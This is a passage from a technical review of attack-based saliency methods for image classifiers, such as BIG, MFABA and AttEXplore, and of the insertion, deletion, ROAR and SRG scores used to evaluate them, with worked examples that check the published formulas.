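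The best illustration of BIG's advantage is a picture labelled "Labrador retriever" that contains a black dog and a white one. Integrated gradients gives more weight to whichever dog contrasts with the reference input, so it picks out the white dog with a black reference and the black dog with a white reference. BIG gives more weight to the black dog, and a separate experiment with altered images supported that result.

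Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of method matters much less for networks trained to resist attacks. On ImageNet, the average distance between the maps from integrated gradients and BIG was 17.07 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.69 for a resistant one. They conclude that anyone willing to train a network this way can use integrated gradients, which takes less computation than BIG, and get nearly the same explanation.

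### Untargeted attacks that reuse their gradients

MFABA drops both the straight line and AGI's list of target classes. It raises the loss for the current class, stops as soon as the decision changes to any other class, and gives feature i the credit

$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \tfrac12\left(\frac{\partial L(x_j)}{\partial x^i} + \frac{\partial L(x_{j+1})}{\partial x^i}\right)\left(x_{j+1}^i - x_j^i\right),$$

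where x₀ is the image and xₙ the adversarial example. Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order Taylor expansion, in which the change in the gradient between two steps stands in for the second derivatives. The result is the familiar trapezoidal rule: for each step, use the average of the slopes at its two ends, where AGI uses only the first.

In the two-feature model with signed steps of 0.25, averaging the slopes assigns 0.231 to a and 0.115 to b, leaving 2% of the fall in F unaccounted for, compared with 6% for AGI. This takes almost no extra computation, because the attack has already computed nearly all the gradients and MFABA stores them.

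The attack usually needs 3 to 10 steps. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues produced 51.6 maps a second, compared with 0.28 for AGI and 0.37 for BIG. Much of the gain over AGI must come from running one search instead of twenty. However, the explanation is narrower, because the map contrasts the predicted class only with the first other class the attack reaches.

Pan and colleagues had used class probabilities in AGI, whereas BIG uses raw scores. Zhu and colleagues give an example of how raw scores can mislead. An attack changes the scores of classes A, B and C from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The decision changes from C to B, but C's score rises, so a map of that score would give the features the wrong sign. Softmax removes the problem here because the probability of C falls from 0.356 to 0.338.

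Their argument against BIG's straight line is weaker. Some points on the line may have a loss no higher than the original image's, and Zhu and colleagues consider these "non-aggressive" points a source of noise. Leaving them out did produce cleaner heatmaps in their examples. But completeness holds only for the whole path, so if some points are left out, the credits may no longer add up to the change in the output.

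### AttEXplore and the frequency domain

*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second complaint about AGI, that it depends on one model's boundary. Most training images lie far from the boundary, so its exact position is partly an accident of training, which an attack that finds the closest crossing may exploit. Transferable attacks have to find changes that also fool other models. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that these changes should reveal more about what matters to the classification and less about the quirks of one boundary.

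They adapted a transferable attack that perturbs images in the frequency domain. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, and its inverse (IDCT) turns the mixture back into pixels. At each step t, AttEXplore does the following:

1. Make N copies of the current image. For each, add a little random noise to the pixels, apply the DCT, multiply every wave's strength by a random number centred on 1, and transform back:
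$$x_i^t = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^t + \mathcal N(0,1)\cdot\tfrac{\epsilon}{255}) \odot \mathcal N(1,\sigma)\big).$$
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at every copy and take the average, g(xᵗ).
3. Move each pixel by η in the direction of the sign of g(xᵗ).
4. Add the product of the movement and g(xᵗ) to the pixel's credit.

They used 20 copies and 10 steps. Unlike MFABA, the attack does not stop when the class changes.

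Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the last two steps simplify to

$$A = \sum_t \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g(x^t)\big)\odot g(x^t) = \eta\sum_t \big|g(x^t)\big| .$$

An AttEXplore map is therefore a sum of absolute gradients, each smoothed over noisy copies. Because no pixel can get negative credit, the map doesn't distinguish pixels that count against the class from those that count for it. It is more like a plain gradient map than the description of the method as integration suggests. With a single step, there is no path, only an average over noisy copies of the original image, and this already scored 0.424 for insertion on InceptionV3 in the paper's tests, compared with 0.464 for ten steps.

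The published proof that the credits sum to the change in the loss also assumes that g is the gradient at xᵗ itself. The method instead averages gradients over perturbed copies of xᵗ, so the credits may not sum to that change.

AttEXplore is hard to rebuild from the paper alone because the listed settings don't fit the formulas. The paper lists a momentum of 1.0 and a "mask control parameter" of 0.5, but neither parameter appears in the formulas. It also sets σ to 16. The formula defines σ as the spread of multipliers centred on 1, and with a spread of 16 the noise would overwhelm the image. The released code presumably does something more sensible, but a reader would have to check.

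### Is changing the input the same as changing the model?

The name AttEXplore refers to "model parameter exploration". The method is meant to show how the decision would change in models with slightly different parameters. Because an explanation of a given model cannot start by altering that model, AttEXplore alters the input instead, based on an argument that the two are equivalent.

Zhu and colleagues argue from a linear model, y = w · x, with w = (1, 2) and x = (3, 4), so y = 11. Setting either the first input or the first weight to zero gives y = 8. They conclude that exploring x is "to some extent" consistent with exploring w.

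AttEXplore adds up gradients, and these differ even in the example, where the outputs agree. With the altered input (0, 4), the gradient with respect to the input is still (1, 2). With the altered weights it is (0, 2), so the first feature gets credit only when the input is altered.

Part of the argument carries over to deep networks, in a more exact form than the paper states. Each of AttEXplore's copies of an image has the same effect on the output as a change in the network's first-layer parameters. The first layer computes Wx + b, with weights W and biases b. Rescaling the frequencies of an image is a linear operation T, and W(Tx) = (WT)x, so the network's output for the rescaled image equals the output of a network with first-layer weights WT for the original. In the same way, adding noise to the pixels is equivalent to shifting the first-layer biases.

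But the matching changes affect only the first layer. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, the new first layer would usually not be a convolution. Changes to later layers, where most of the parameters are, have no general counterpart in the input. The gradients also differ, because by the chain rule the altered network's gradient at the original image contains an extra factor of T (transposed). AttEXplore leaves this factor out because it differentiates with respect to the copy.

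AttEXplore averages one model's gradients over a neighbourhood of images. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, and it can be justified without reference to other models. Zhu and colleagues also wanted maps that would hold up when a test keeps only the most important pixels, which leaves much of the network inactive. That motive is easier to defend as engineering. The insertion test creates these conditions, so a good insertion score partly confirms that the method does what they designed it to do.

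### Staying close to the image

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed Local Attribution in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, taking the opposite view of how far an attack should go. They object that path methods take gradients at points that may resemble nothing the model would ever receive. For an input (6, 8, 6, 10) and a reference input of zeros, integrated gradients takes a gradient at (3, 4, 3, 5). Attacks have a similar problem, since in their example the model no longer predicted the original class after two steps. They argue that once the important features are gone, the gradients of the remaining ones mean little.

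They therefore limit each pixel's movement to a fraction of its own value, xᵢ/s. With their setting of s = 20, no pixel moves by more than 5%. The credit of pixel i is

$$\mathrm{LA}_i = \mathbb E\left[(\hat x_i - \tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(\tilde x)}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right],$$

where x̃ is a point in this small region and x̂ is the point one attack step away. The attack step is essential. If the method compared the image with random points around it, increases and decreases in the loss would cancel to a first approximation and every credit would come out as zero.

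Zhu and colleagues use both untargeted and targeted steps. In an untargeted attack on the usual loss, each rival class influences the gradient in proportion to its probability, so unlikely classes have little effect. The targeted steps are added to include these classes, and their targets are chosen in descending order of confidence. Choosing targets this way addresses the objection that AGI's random draw can miss the closest rivals.

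Every step is proportional to the pixel's own value, and this has a side effect. In the untargeted part, the credit added at each step is xᵢ/(2s) times the absolute gradient. A pixel with value zero cannot move and gets no credit, so the blind spot of integrated gradients with a black reference input, which AGI had removed, returns. (If a program first shifts pixel values so that their average is zero, the blind spot falls on average-coloured pixels instead of black ones.)

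Zhu and colleagues define a point as out-of-distribution if the model no longer makes the original decision there, which is not what the term normally means. By their definition, an ordinary photograph of a dog is out-of-distribution for a picture of a cat, but a badly degraded picture of the cat is not, as long as the model still recognises the cat. Their argument supports staying near the image, but it doesn't show that gradients stop being informative where the predicted class changes.

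The setting s determines the size of the region and, in the published algorithm, also the number of target classes. With s = 20 and 20 rounds, an image needs about 420 steps. When Zhu and colleagues varied s, insertion scores peaked at s = 10, but this test cannot separate the effect of region size from that of the number of targets.

### Swapping the attack

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced Iterative Search Attribution in *Iterative Search Attribution for Deep Neural Networks*. The method alternates between raising and lowering the loss, clipping the less important features as it goes. A scale parameter gives the features found in each round more weight than those from the round before. The idea came from the way diffusion models refine an image over many rounds.

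AttEXplore++, from December 2024, keeps AttEXplore's rule for the credits and replaces the attack that supplies g. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* compares nine replacements. Two of them, the basic iterated attack and projected gradient descent, are ordinary attacks. The other seven aim at transferability. Several of these average the gradient over randomly resized, shifted or rescaled versions of the image. Another common device is momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction:

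$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t)\rVert_1}.$$

The final method uses whichever attack did best on each model. For InceptionV3 and the transformer ViT-B/16, this was MIG, which replaces ∇L in the momentum formula with integrated gradients. For the other three networks, it was GRA, which combines the gradient at the current image with gradients at random neighbours. Using MIG weakens the claim that adversarial examples free the user from choosing a reference input, because the integrated gradients in the attack require one.

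The same work defends continuing the attack after the class has changed, arguing that the extra steps make adversarial examples more transferable. MFABA stops when the class changes, and Local Attribution treats everything beyond that point as misleading. The same core group published these three incompatible answers to when an attack should stop, each with favourable scores.

FAMPE makes a smaller change to AttEXplore. It divides the image's frequencies into low and high, with the cut-off placed so that the low band holds 90% of the image's energy, and multiplies the two bands by

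$$\alpha\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma)\ \text{(low)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma)\ \text{(high)}.$$

Yavari and colleagues reasoned that AttEXplore loses fine detail because it treats all frequencies alike. They describe α as controlling the amount of noise in each frequency band, but in their formula it also scales the image itself, because the random multipliers are centred on 1. At α = 0 the low frequencies vanish and only edges and texture remain, and at α = 1 only a blur remains. An improvement at low α could therefore come from removing broad shading rather than from exploring high frequencies with noise. The reported improvement is also doubtful because the main results use the best of eleven values of α for each image. With any single value, FAMPE's insertion score is below AttEXplore's on three of the four networks.

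### Generated images and attacked regions

Researchers in medical imaging arrived at similar formulas by a different method. They train a generative network to produce a realistic counterpart of a scan that the classifier assigns to the other class, such as a healthy version of a diseased lung, and show the doctor the difference between the two images. Charachon, Cournède and colleagues point out in *Visual Explanation by Unifying Adversarial Generation and Feature Importance Attributions* that this difference can mislead. If bone slightly influences the classifier, the generator will darken it. Bone is very bright in a CT scan, so the difference there will be large even though the influence is small.

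Their remedy is to weight the difference by gradients along a straight line γ from the scan x to the generated image xₐ:

$$E(x) = (x_a - x)^2 \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(\gamma(u))\right| du .$$

A path through realistic images would have been better in principle, but it requires the generator's derivatives, which can amount to a billion numbers at each point. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, the best version of the method, which also smooths the map, scored 0.335 for overlap with the marked regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference image alone scored 0.299, and integrated gradients scored 0.170.

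The formula squares each pixel's change, which works against its purpose. If two pixels have equal gradients and one changes four times as much as the other, it gets sixteen times the credit, compared with four times under integrated gradients. Bright bone can therefore still dominate the map unless its gradients are very small.

Rahnama and Tseng, in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, skip the integration and use the attack's changes directly. They assume that whoever can fool a model knows "what the model may be thinking". They run an attack whose steps follow the size of the gradient as well as its sign, and keep the pixels with the largest changes, the top and bottom 15%. They then divide the picture into segments of similar colour and present the segments with the highest share of these pixels as the explanation.

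To justify the 15% threshold, they repeated the attack on selected pixels. With ResNet34 on ImageNet, attacking only the 30% of pixels at the two extremes cut accuracy to 7%, while attacking only the 70% in between left it at 88%. This shows that an attack needs the strongly changed pixels to succeed, but not that the model used them to classify the original picture.

### Sensitivity and reliance

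The standard objection to this whole family of methods is that an attack finds the features that would change the decision if someone altered them. A user who asks why an image was classified as "koala" usually wants to know which features produced the decision, and the two sets of features can differ.

The linear model from the AttEXplore paper shows how much they can differ. The table gives the ratio of the two features' credits in three cases. For BIG and the attacks, we assume that the model classifies inputs by comparing y with some threshold, and that x lies above it.

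| Method | w = (1, 2), x = (3, 4) | w = (1, 2), x = (3, 0) | w = (1, −2), x = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 : 8 | 3 : 0 | 3 : −8 |
| BIG | 1 : 4 | 1 : 4 | 1 : 4 |
| AttEXplore | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 |
| Local Attribution, untargeted steps | 3 : 8 | 3 : 0 | 3 : 8 |

In the middle case the second feature is zero, so it adds nothing to the output, but BIG and AttEXplore give it most of the credit because a small change to it would have the largest effect. In the last case the second feature lowers the output, and only integrated gradients shows this. The credits from BIG and AttEXplore don't depend on the input in this model. BIG's are proportional to the squares of the weights, and AttEXplore's to their absolute values.

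Neither column of answers is simply wrong. Wang and colleagues note in their review that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition, and the credits that integrated gradients assigns depend on taking zero to mean "absent". The attack-based answer is better for someone who wants to know what would most easily overturn a decision, for example to test its safety, but it is a mistake to present it as an account of what the model relied on.

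A network's sensitivity to invisible changes can also be a sign that it really relies on the patterns being changed. Wang and colleagues cite 2019 research by Ilyas and colleagues reporting that ordinary networks use patterns that help them classify but that tiny changes can reverse. If a network does use such a pattern, an attack that exploits it has found part of the true explanation, even if the pattern looks meaningless to people.

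In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu and his co-workers accept the objection as it applies to AGI, conceding that the method may focus too much on sensitivity to small perturbations and neglect critical features of normal inputs. They respond by using transferable attacks, because a change that fools many models probably alters features that all of them need rather than exploiting a weakness of one.

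This helps against one version of the objection, that attacks exploit accidents of a single boundary. It does not fix the problem in the middle column of the table. If ten linear models all had weights close to (1, 2), the same attack would fool them all, and the feature with value zero would still get most of the credit. A method that favours weaknesses shared between models is also liable to understate faults peculiar to one model, such as a network's learned reliance on a hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays. People often use saliency maps to find such faults.

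The experimental support is mixed as well. On InceptionV3, six of the seven transferable attacks in the AttEXplore++ comparison gave higher insertion scores than projected gradient descent, which fits the theory. But on the transformer MaxViT-T, projected gradient descent scored 0.540 and beat six of the seven, with only GRA ahead at 0.636. If transferability were what improves the maps, the results should not depend so much on which network the maps explain. A more direct test would compare each attack's insertion score with its measured success against other models.

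## How the fill value changes insertion and deletion rankings

A model might score a two-pixel image as s = x₁ + 2x₂, which gives the input (0.9, 0.6) a score of 2.1. The fill value replaces any pixel that is removed. If the fill is black (0), removing the first pixel lowers the score by 0.9 and removing the second lowers it by 1.2, so a good map should rank the second pixel first. With the same model and input but a mid-grey fill (0.5), the drops are 0.4 and 0.2, so a good map should rank the first pixel first.

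The table shows what this does to the scores, with areas measured under straight lines as in the earlier four-pixel example.

| Fill | Pixel ranked first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Second | 0.975 | 1.125 | 0.15 |
| Black | First | 1.125 | 0.975 | −0.15 |
| Grey | Second | 1.85 | 1.75 | −0.10 |
| Grey | First | 1.75 | 1.85 | 0.10 |

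Replacing pixel i of a linear model with a fill value b lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − b), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. Integrated gradients gives the pixel exactly this credit when b is its reference input, so a removal test on a linear model always favours integrated gradients with a reference that matches the fill. In this model, the plain gradient, AGI, BIG and AttEXplore all rank pixels by weight alone. All four put the second pixel first, which gives them the best possible scores with a black fill and the worst possible with a grey one.

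### Two propositions about linear models

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, made the same point for linear models with any number of pixels. (The "baseline" of their title is the fill value.) Their first proposition concerns a fill of zero. If u₁, u₂, … is the order in which the test removes the d pixels, the deletion score is

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\, w_{u_k} x_{u_k}.$$

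Removing the first pixel lowers all d later readings, removing the second lowers d − 1, and so on, so the score is lowest when the pixels with the largest products wᵢxᵢ are removed first. Four methods rank pixels this way in a linear model: integrated gradients with a zero reference, gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value), occlusion (blanking one feature at a time and recording the drop), and RISE, the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues. The printed proof omits the minus sign and gives the integrated gradients attributions as half their correct values, but neither error affects the result.

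The second proposition has a sign error that does affect its conclusion. The test removes a pixel by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to its value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image. Both rank pixels by weight. But the noise averages +0.5, so removing a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. In the two-pixel model, the average score goes from 2.1 to 3.1 to 3.6 if the second pixel is removed first, and from 2.1 to 2.6 to 3.6 if the first pixel is removed first. Ranking by weight removes the second pixel first, so it gives the highest deletion score, which is the worst. The proposition holds if the test subtracts the noise instead. With noise that averages zero, all rankings tie on average.

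The broader claim still holds after the correction, because a zero fill favours ranking by wᵢxᵢ and subtracted noise favours ranking by wᵢ. However, the second proposition doesn't describe the noise fills in the paper's experiments, which replace the pixel instead of subtracting noise from it. Replacing a pixel with uniform noise lowers a linear score by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average, the same amount as a mid-grey fill.

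### Eleven fill values on ResNet50

For deep networks there is no such formula, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect. They tested over 15 saliency methods at their default settings on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 2,000 validation images for deletion. Their 11 fills were:

- **Single colours:** zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the image's own mean colour, and a random colour.
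- **Noise:** uniform or normal.
- **Shuffled pixels:** across the whole image or within a small area.
- **Scrambled waves:** the strengths or the phases of the wave patterns that make up the image, in random order.

The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, which is odd because under the linear theory both scores should be equally sensitive to the fill value.

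To find out why, they measured how far out-of-distribution the image was at every step of both tests, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's own feature space. They then marked the steps in which each curve accumulates 80% of its area. The images at these steps are mostly close to the training data for deletion but mostly far from it for insertion. This is partly because a deletion curve falls quickly, so most of its area comes from nearly intact images, while an insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of fill and accumulates its area over many partly filled ones.

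Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion gives the best score to whichever map returns the network to familiar input in the fewest steps. Maps would do about equally well at this whatever the fill value, which would explain why the rankings agree across fills. If this explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence that the rankings are faithful.

The 80% figure is a cut-off the researchers chose, and distance from the training data is a matter of degree. The measurement shows that the insertion score comes mainly from images far from the training data. It doesn't show that the resulting ranking is wrong, because a region that quickly restores recognition may well be the one the network uses.

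Insertion's stability may also be specific to ResNet50. On a vision transformer, with 9 fills and 6,000 maps, insertion rankings depended on the fill more than they had on ResNet50, and deletion rankings were as unstable as before.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

According to Picard and colleagues, a good fill removes the information in the pixels it covers and keeps the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how much the network's class scores shrink as the fill covers more of the image. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. ResNet50 assigned a class with high confidence to images containing only the fill, for several fills that look empty to a person.

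Whether a network treats a fill value as missing information also depends on how the network was trained. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet50 networks. The standard one soon lost confidence as patches of the image were replaced with the average colour. The other, trained on heavily altered images, had learned to ignore uninformative patches and still recognised the object when most of it was covered.

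One obvious remedy, which Blücher and colleagues favour, is to have a generative model fill the removed region with something realistic. They rate each fill by its R-OMS score, which is the classifier's remaining confidence in the original class when the fill covers randomly chosen regions, averaged over all amounts of covering. They take a high score to mean that the classifier's outputs on the altered images are reliable. A diffusion model, which is a type of generative model, got the highest score.

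Picard and colleagues object that filling the covered region with a generator can put the evidence back. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the winter scene. Confidence barely falls, and the correct map gets a bad deletion score. The R-OMS score therefore cannot distinguish a network that handles the natural-looking image well from a generator that has restored what the test was supposed to remove, since confidence can stay high in both cases.

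Their own proposal is a fill image computed separately for each network. They build it from waves, with the strengths r fixed at the dataset's average, and search for the phases φ that bring the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2 , \qquad x^* = \mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*}).$$

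Here f_ℓ is the network up to that layer and 𝓕⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives zeros and outputs only its fixed biases. The fill image x* removed information more efficiently than the existing fills and stayed closer to the training data.

Part of this improvement is built in, since a fill optimised to suppress the last layer's input will do well on a measure based on that layer's output. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Although x* is empty as a complete image, a patch of it pasted into a photograph, with a visible edge around it, may not be. The nine networks also produced very different fill images, so comparing scores across networks means comparing tests with different fills. The proposal eases the trade-off, but without a known correct answer to check against, there is no way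 to tell whether it makes the ranking of methods more accurate.

### Insertion or deletion?

Researchers who build attack-based methods usually trust insertion more than deletion because, as Pan and colleagues noted, erasing a few pixels can itself act as an adversarial attack. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* makes this a general rule, using insertion as the primary score and deletion as an auxiliary one. On InceptionV3, the paper's method, AttEXplore++, has the highest insertion score of the twelve methods compared and the second-worst deletion score.

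Some evidence for the adversarial effect comes from a removal test described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), in which a simple algorithm painted over the removed pixels. When pixels were removed in the order ranked by integrated gradients, the output fell much faster at first than with two other methods, then stalled. The review attributes this to adversarial examples that did not arise with the other two methods. A fast early fall improves the deletion score, so deletion can overrate a method that finds fragile pixels.

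*Making Sense of Dependence* argues that deletion is preferable to insertion. Deletion starts from the real image, so its early and most influential steps test the network near the input that the map explains. Insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from that input, where the fill is likely to affect the score. Picard and colleagues' measurements support this argument, but the paper favors the score on which its own method does best. On ResNet50, its method beats RISE on deletion (0.105 to 0.114, where lower is better) and loses to it on insertion (0.481 to 0.554, where higher is better).

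The two arguments are compatible, because a flaw in one score doesn't make the other reliable. Deletion can overstate the importance of fragile pixels while the input is still close to the original image, and insertion can mostly measure how a network handles unusual images.

Some of the disagreement between insertion and deletion comes from how finely a map is drawn, not from adversarial effects. *Making Sense of Dependence* divides the image into a grid. Refining that grid from 6 to 10 cells per side on MobileNetV2 improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports the same trade-off for an attack-based method, where blurring the maps improved insertion and worsened deletion. That method was clearly the best on deletion but only joint third on insertion, so attack-based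 methods don't always depend on the insertion metric for good results.

Networks trained to resist attacks should show little of the adversarial effect, but they are also much less confident than ordinary networks, which lowers both the insertion and deletion curves whatever the quality of the maps. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) found that all such networks beat ordinary ones on deletion and lost to them on insertion. Across ten networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a correlation of 0.88. The paper advises against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs.

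### Earlier evidence from small images

Tomsett and colleagues had found most of these problems by 2019, on a much smaller scale. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They removed pixels in order of relevance, starting with either the most relevant, as in deletion, or the least relevant. Their main measure is the average drop in confidence over the first L pixels removed, up to L = 100.

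*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the k most important of d pixels produces the same image as removing the d − k least important ones. If insertion and removal use the same fill value and change one pixel per step, the insertion curve is therefore the least-relevant-first removal curve in reverse.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the dataset's mean colour as the fill, while SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did best with a random colour. Removing the least relevant pixels first gave the same ranking for both fills, but it was the opposite of the ranking from removing the most relevant pixels first. The edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best, and gradient × input came last.

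Tomsett and colleagues offer a partial explanation. An edge detector gives low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, and recolouring these removes little that the network needs. Replacing all the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge, whereas random colours break it up. With the mean colour, methods that rank edges highly therefore look worse than they should when those pixels are replaced first. The fill here favours one style of map for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

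They also looked at how much the scores varied between images. With 10,000 images the averages were very precise, but the individual scores were spread widely around them. To measure whether different images rank the methods in the same order, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement between rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are as good as random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

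| Test (most relevant first, L = 100) | Alpha with the edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-colour fill | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Random-colour fill | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The 0.48 is the highest value in the study, in large part because the edge detector ranks low on nearly every image in this test. The average ranking can still be correct when alpha is low, because a method can be reliably better on average and still do worse on a large share of individual images. But the average is little help in deciding which map to trust for a particular scan.

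Tomsett and colleagues studied one small network, and they present the study as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. Picard and colleagues' results on ImageNet suggest that the dependence on the fill value is not limited to small images.

### Retraining after removal

One way to address the out-of-distribution problem is to include the altered images in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this method ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

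1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, from 10% to 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map found the informative pixels.

The argument for retraining comes from tests of ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels are removed at random. A network retrained on such images reaches 63.53%, so most of the information needed was still there, and most of the original fall came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images.

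Hooker and colleagues also built a test case in which they knew that only four of the 16 features carried information about the class. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

On real photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two of its variants did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients over those copies. These results held on three datasets, with five networks trained for each altered dataset.

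After retraining, the test no longer evaluates the original network, because the retrained network can learn to use features that the original ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the water around them. A correct map ranks the water first, but once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the hulls. Accuracy then stays high, and the map looks bad. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking in this way. They suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy as more of the input is removed, which would reveal when the last copy of the information disappears. But such a drop would still show what the data contain rather than what the original network used.

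ROAR also gives only one score per method and cannot score an individual map, as Tomsett and colleagues note. It requires enormous computation too, and Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets to run it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test persistently favours blurry maps. A plausible contributing cause is that a retrained network can use the outline of a sharply drawn hole to infer what was removed. Retraining removes one distortion, but ROAR, like deletion and insertion, is still biased towards a certain style of map.

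### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to use the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, in the hope that the fill's effects on the two will cancel. Li and colleagues and at least two other groups have proposed this. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues call it DiffID in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, and Blücher and colleagues call it the symmetric relevance gain (SRG).

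For a removed share δ, DiffID is

$$\psi(\delta) = F(\text{image with only the top } 1-\delta \text{ of pixels}) - F(\text{image without the top } \delta \text{ of pixels}).$$

Both images contain the same number of filled pixels, so a loss of confidence caused by the filling alone should affect both equally. (In the paper's text, the deletion half removes the least important pixels. This must be a mistake, because the two images would then be identical and the difference always zero.) Yang and colleagues fill with a mean colour instead of black to limit artificial edges. They acknowledge that the measure still doesn't completely avoid distribution shift.

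The cancellation depends on the two images being equally strange, which equal numbers of filled pixels don't guarantee. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in confidence partly to lost information and partly to the isolation of the remaining pixels. A map that marks one compact region leaves a solid patch in one image and a solid hole in the other, while a scattered map leaves many isolated pixels in both.

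Yang and colleagues tested their own saliency method, local path integration, with this measure on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and report that it consistently beat the others. Their table of separate insertion and deletion scores supports that claim for VGG-16, where the differences are 0.312 for local path integration, 0.300 for AGI and 0.214 for the plain gradient. For ResNet-34, the same table puts the plain gradient first, with 0.312 against 0.290 for local path integration and 0.253 for AGI. The plain gradient leads there because its deletion score, 0.175, is far better than any other method's, so either that score is a misprint or the claim is wrong.

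Blücher and colleagues tested this more systematically. They combined five kinds of fill, four sizes of image patch and two networks into 40 set-ups, and ranked a handful of standard methods on 100 ImageNet images in each. Deletion produced 17 different rankings and insertion 23. The next table shows how three of the methods fared with two of the fills, one that pastes in pieces of a random training image and one that uses the diffusion model. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

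| Place | Training-image fill, deletion | Training-image fill, insertion | Diffusion fill, deletion | Diffusion fill, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |

Integrated gradients is first or last depending on the fill and the score.

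Their explanation starts from R, the area that a random ranking gets with a particular fill (the R-OMS score). A deletion score can improve on random by at most R, because the area cannot fall below zero, and an insertion score can improve on it by at most 1 − R. If the fill destroys confidence at once, R is close to zero and deletion has almost no room to separate good maps from random ones. If the fill hardly hurts, insertion has the same problem. Adding the two improvements removes R:

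$$\mathrm{SRG} = (\text{insertion} - R) + (R - \text{deletion}) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}.$$

With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 distinct rankings, which differed by swaps between adjacent entries near the bottom. The standard deviation of LRP's score across set-ups was about 0.105 for deletion, 0.113 for insertion and 0.022 for SRG.

Picard and colleagues then tested SRG on 12 methods and 10 fills, using 14,000 maps from a ResNet50, and found it as unstable as the scores it combines. They suggest that the earlier test lacked fills that remove much information. Another possible reason is that with more methods, close scores have more chances to swap places, so the number of different rankings tends to rise even if the scores are equally noisy.

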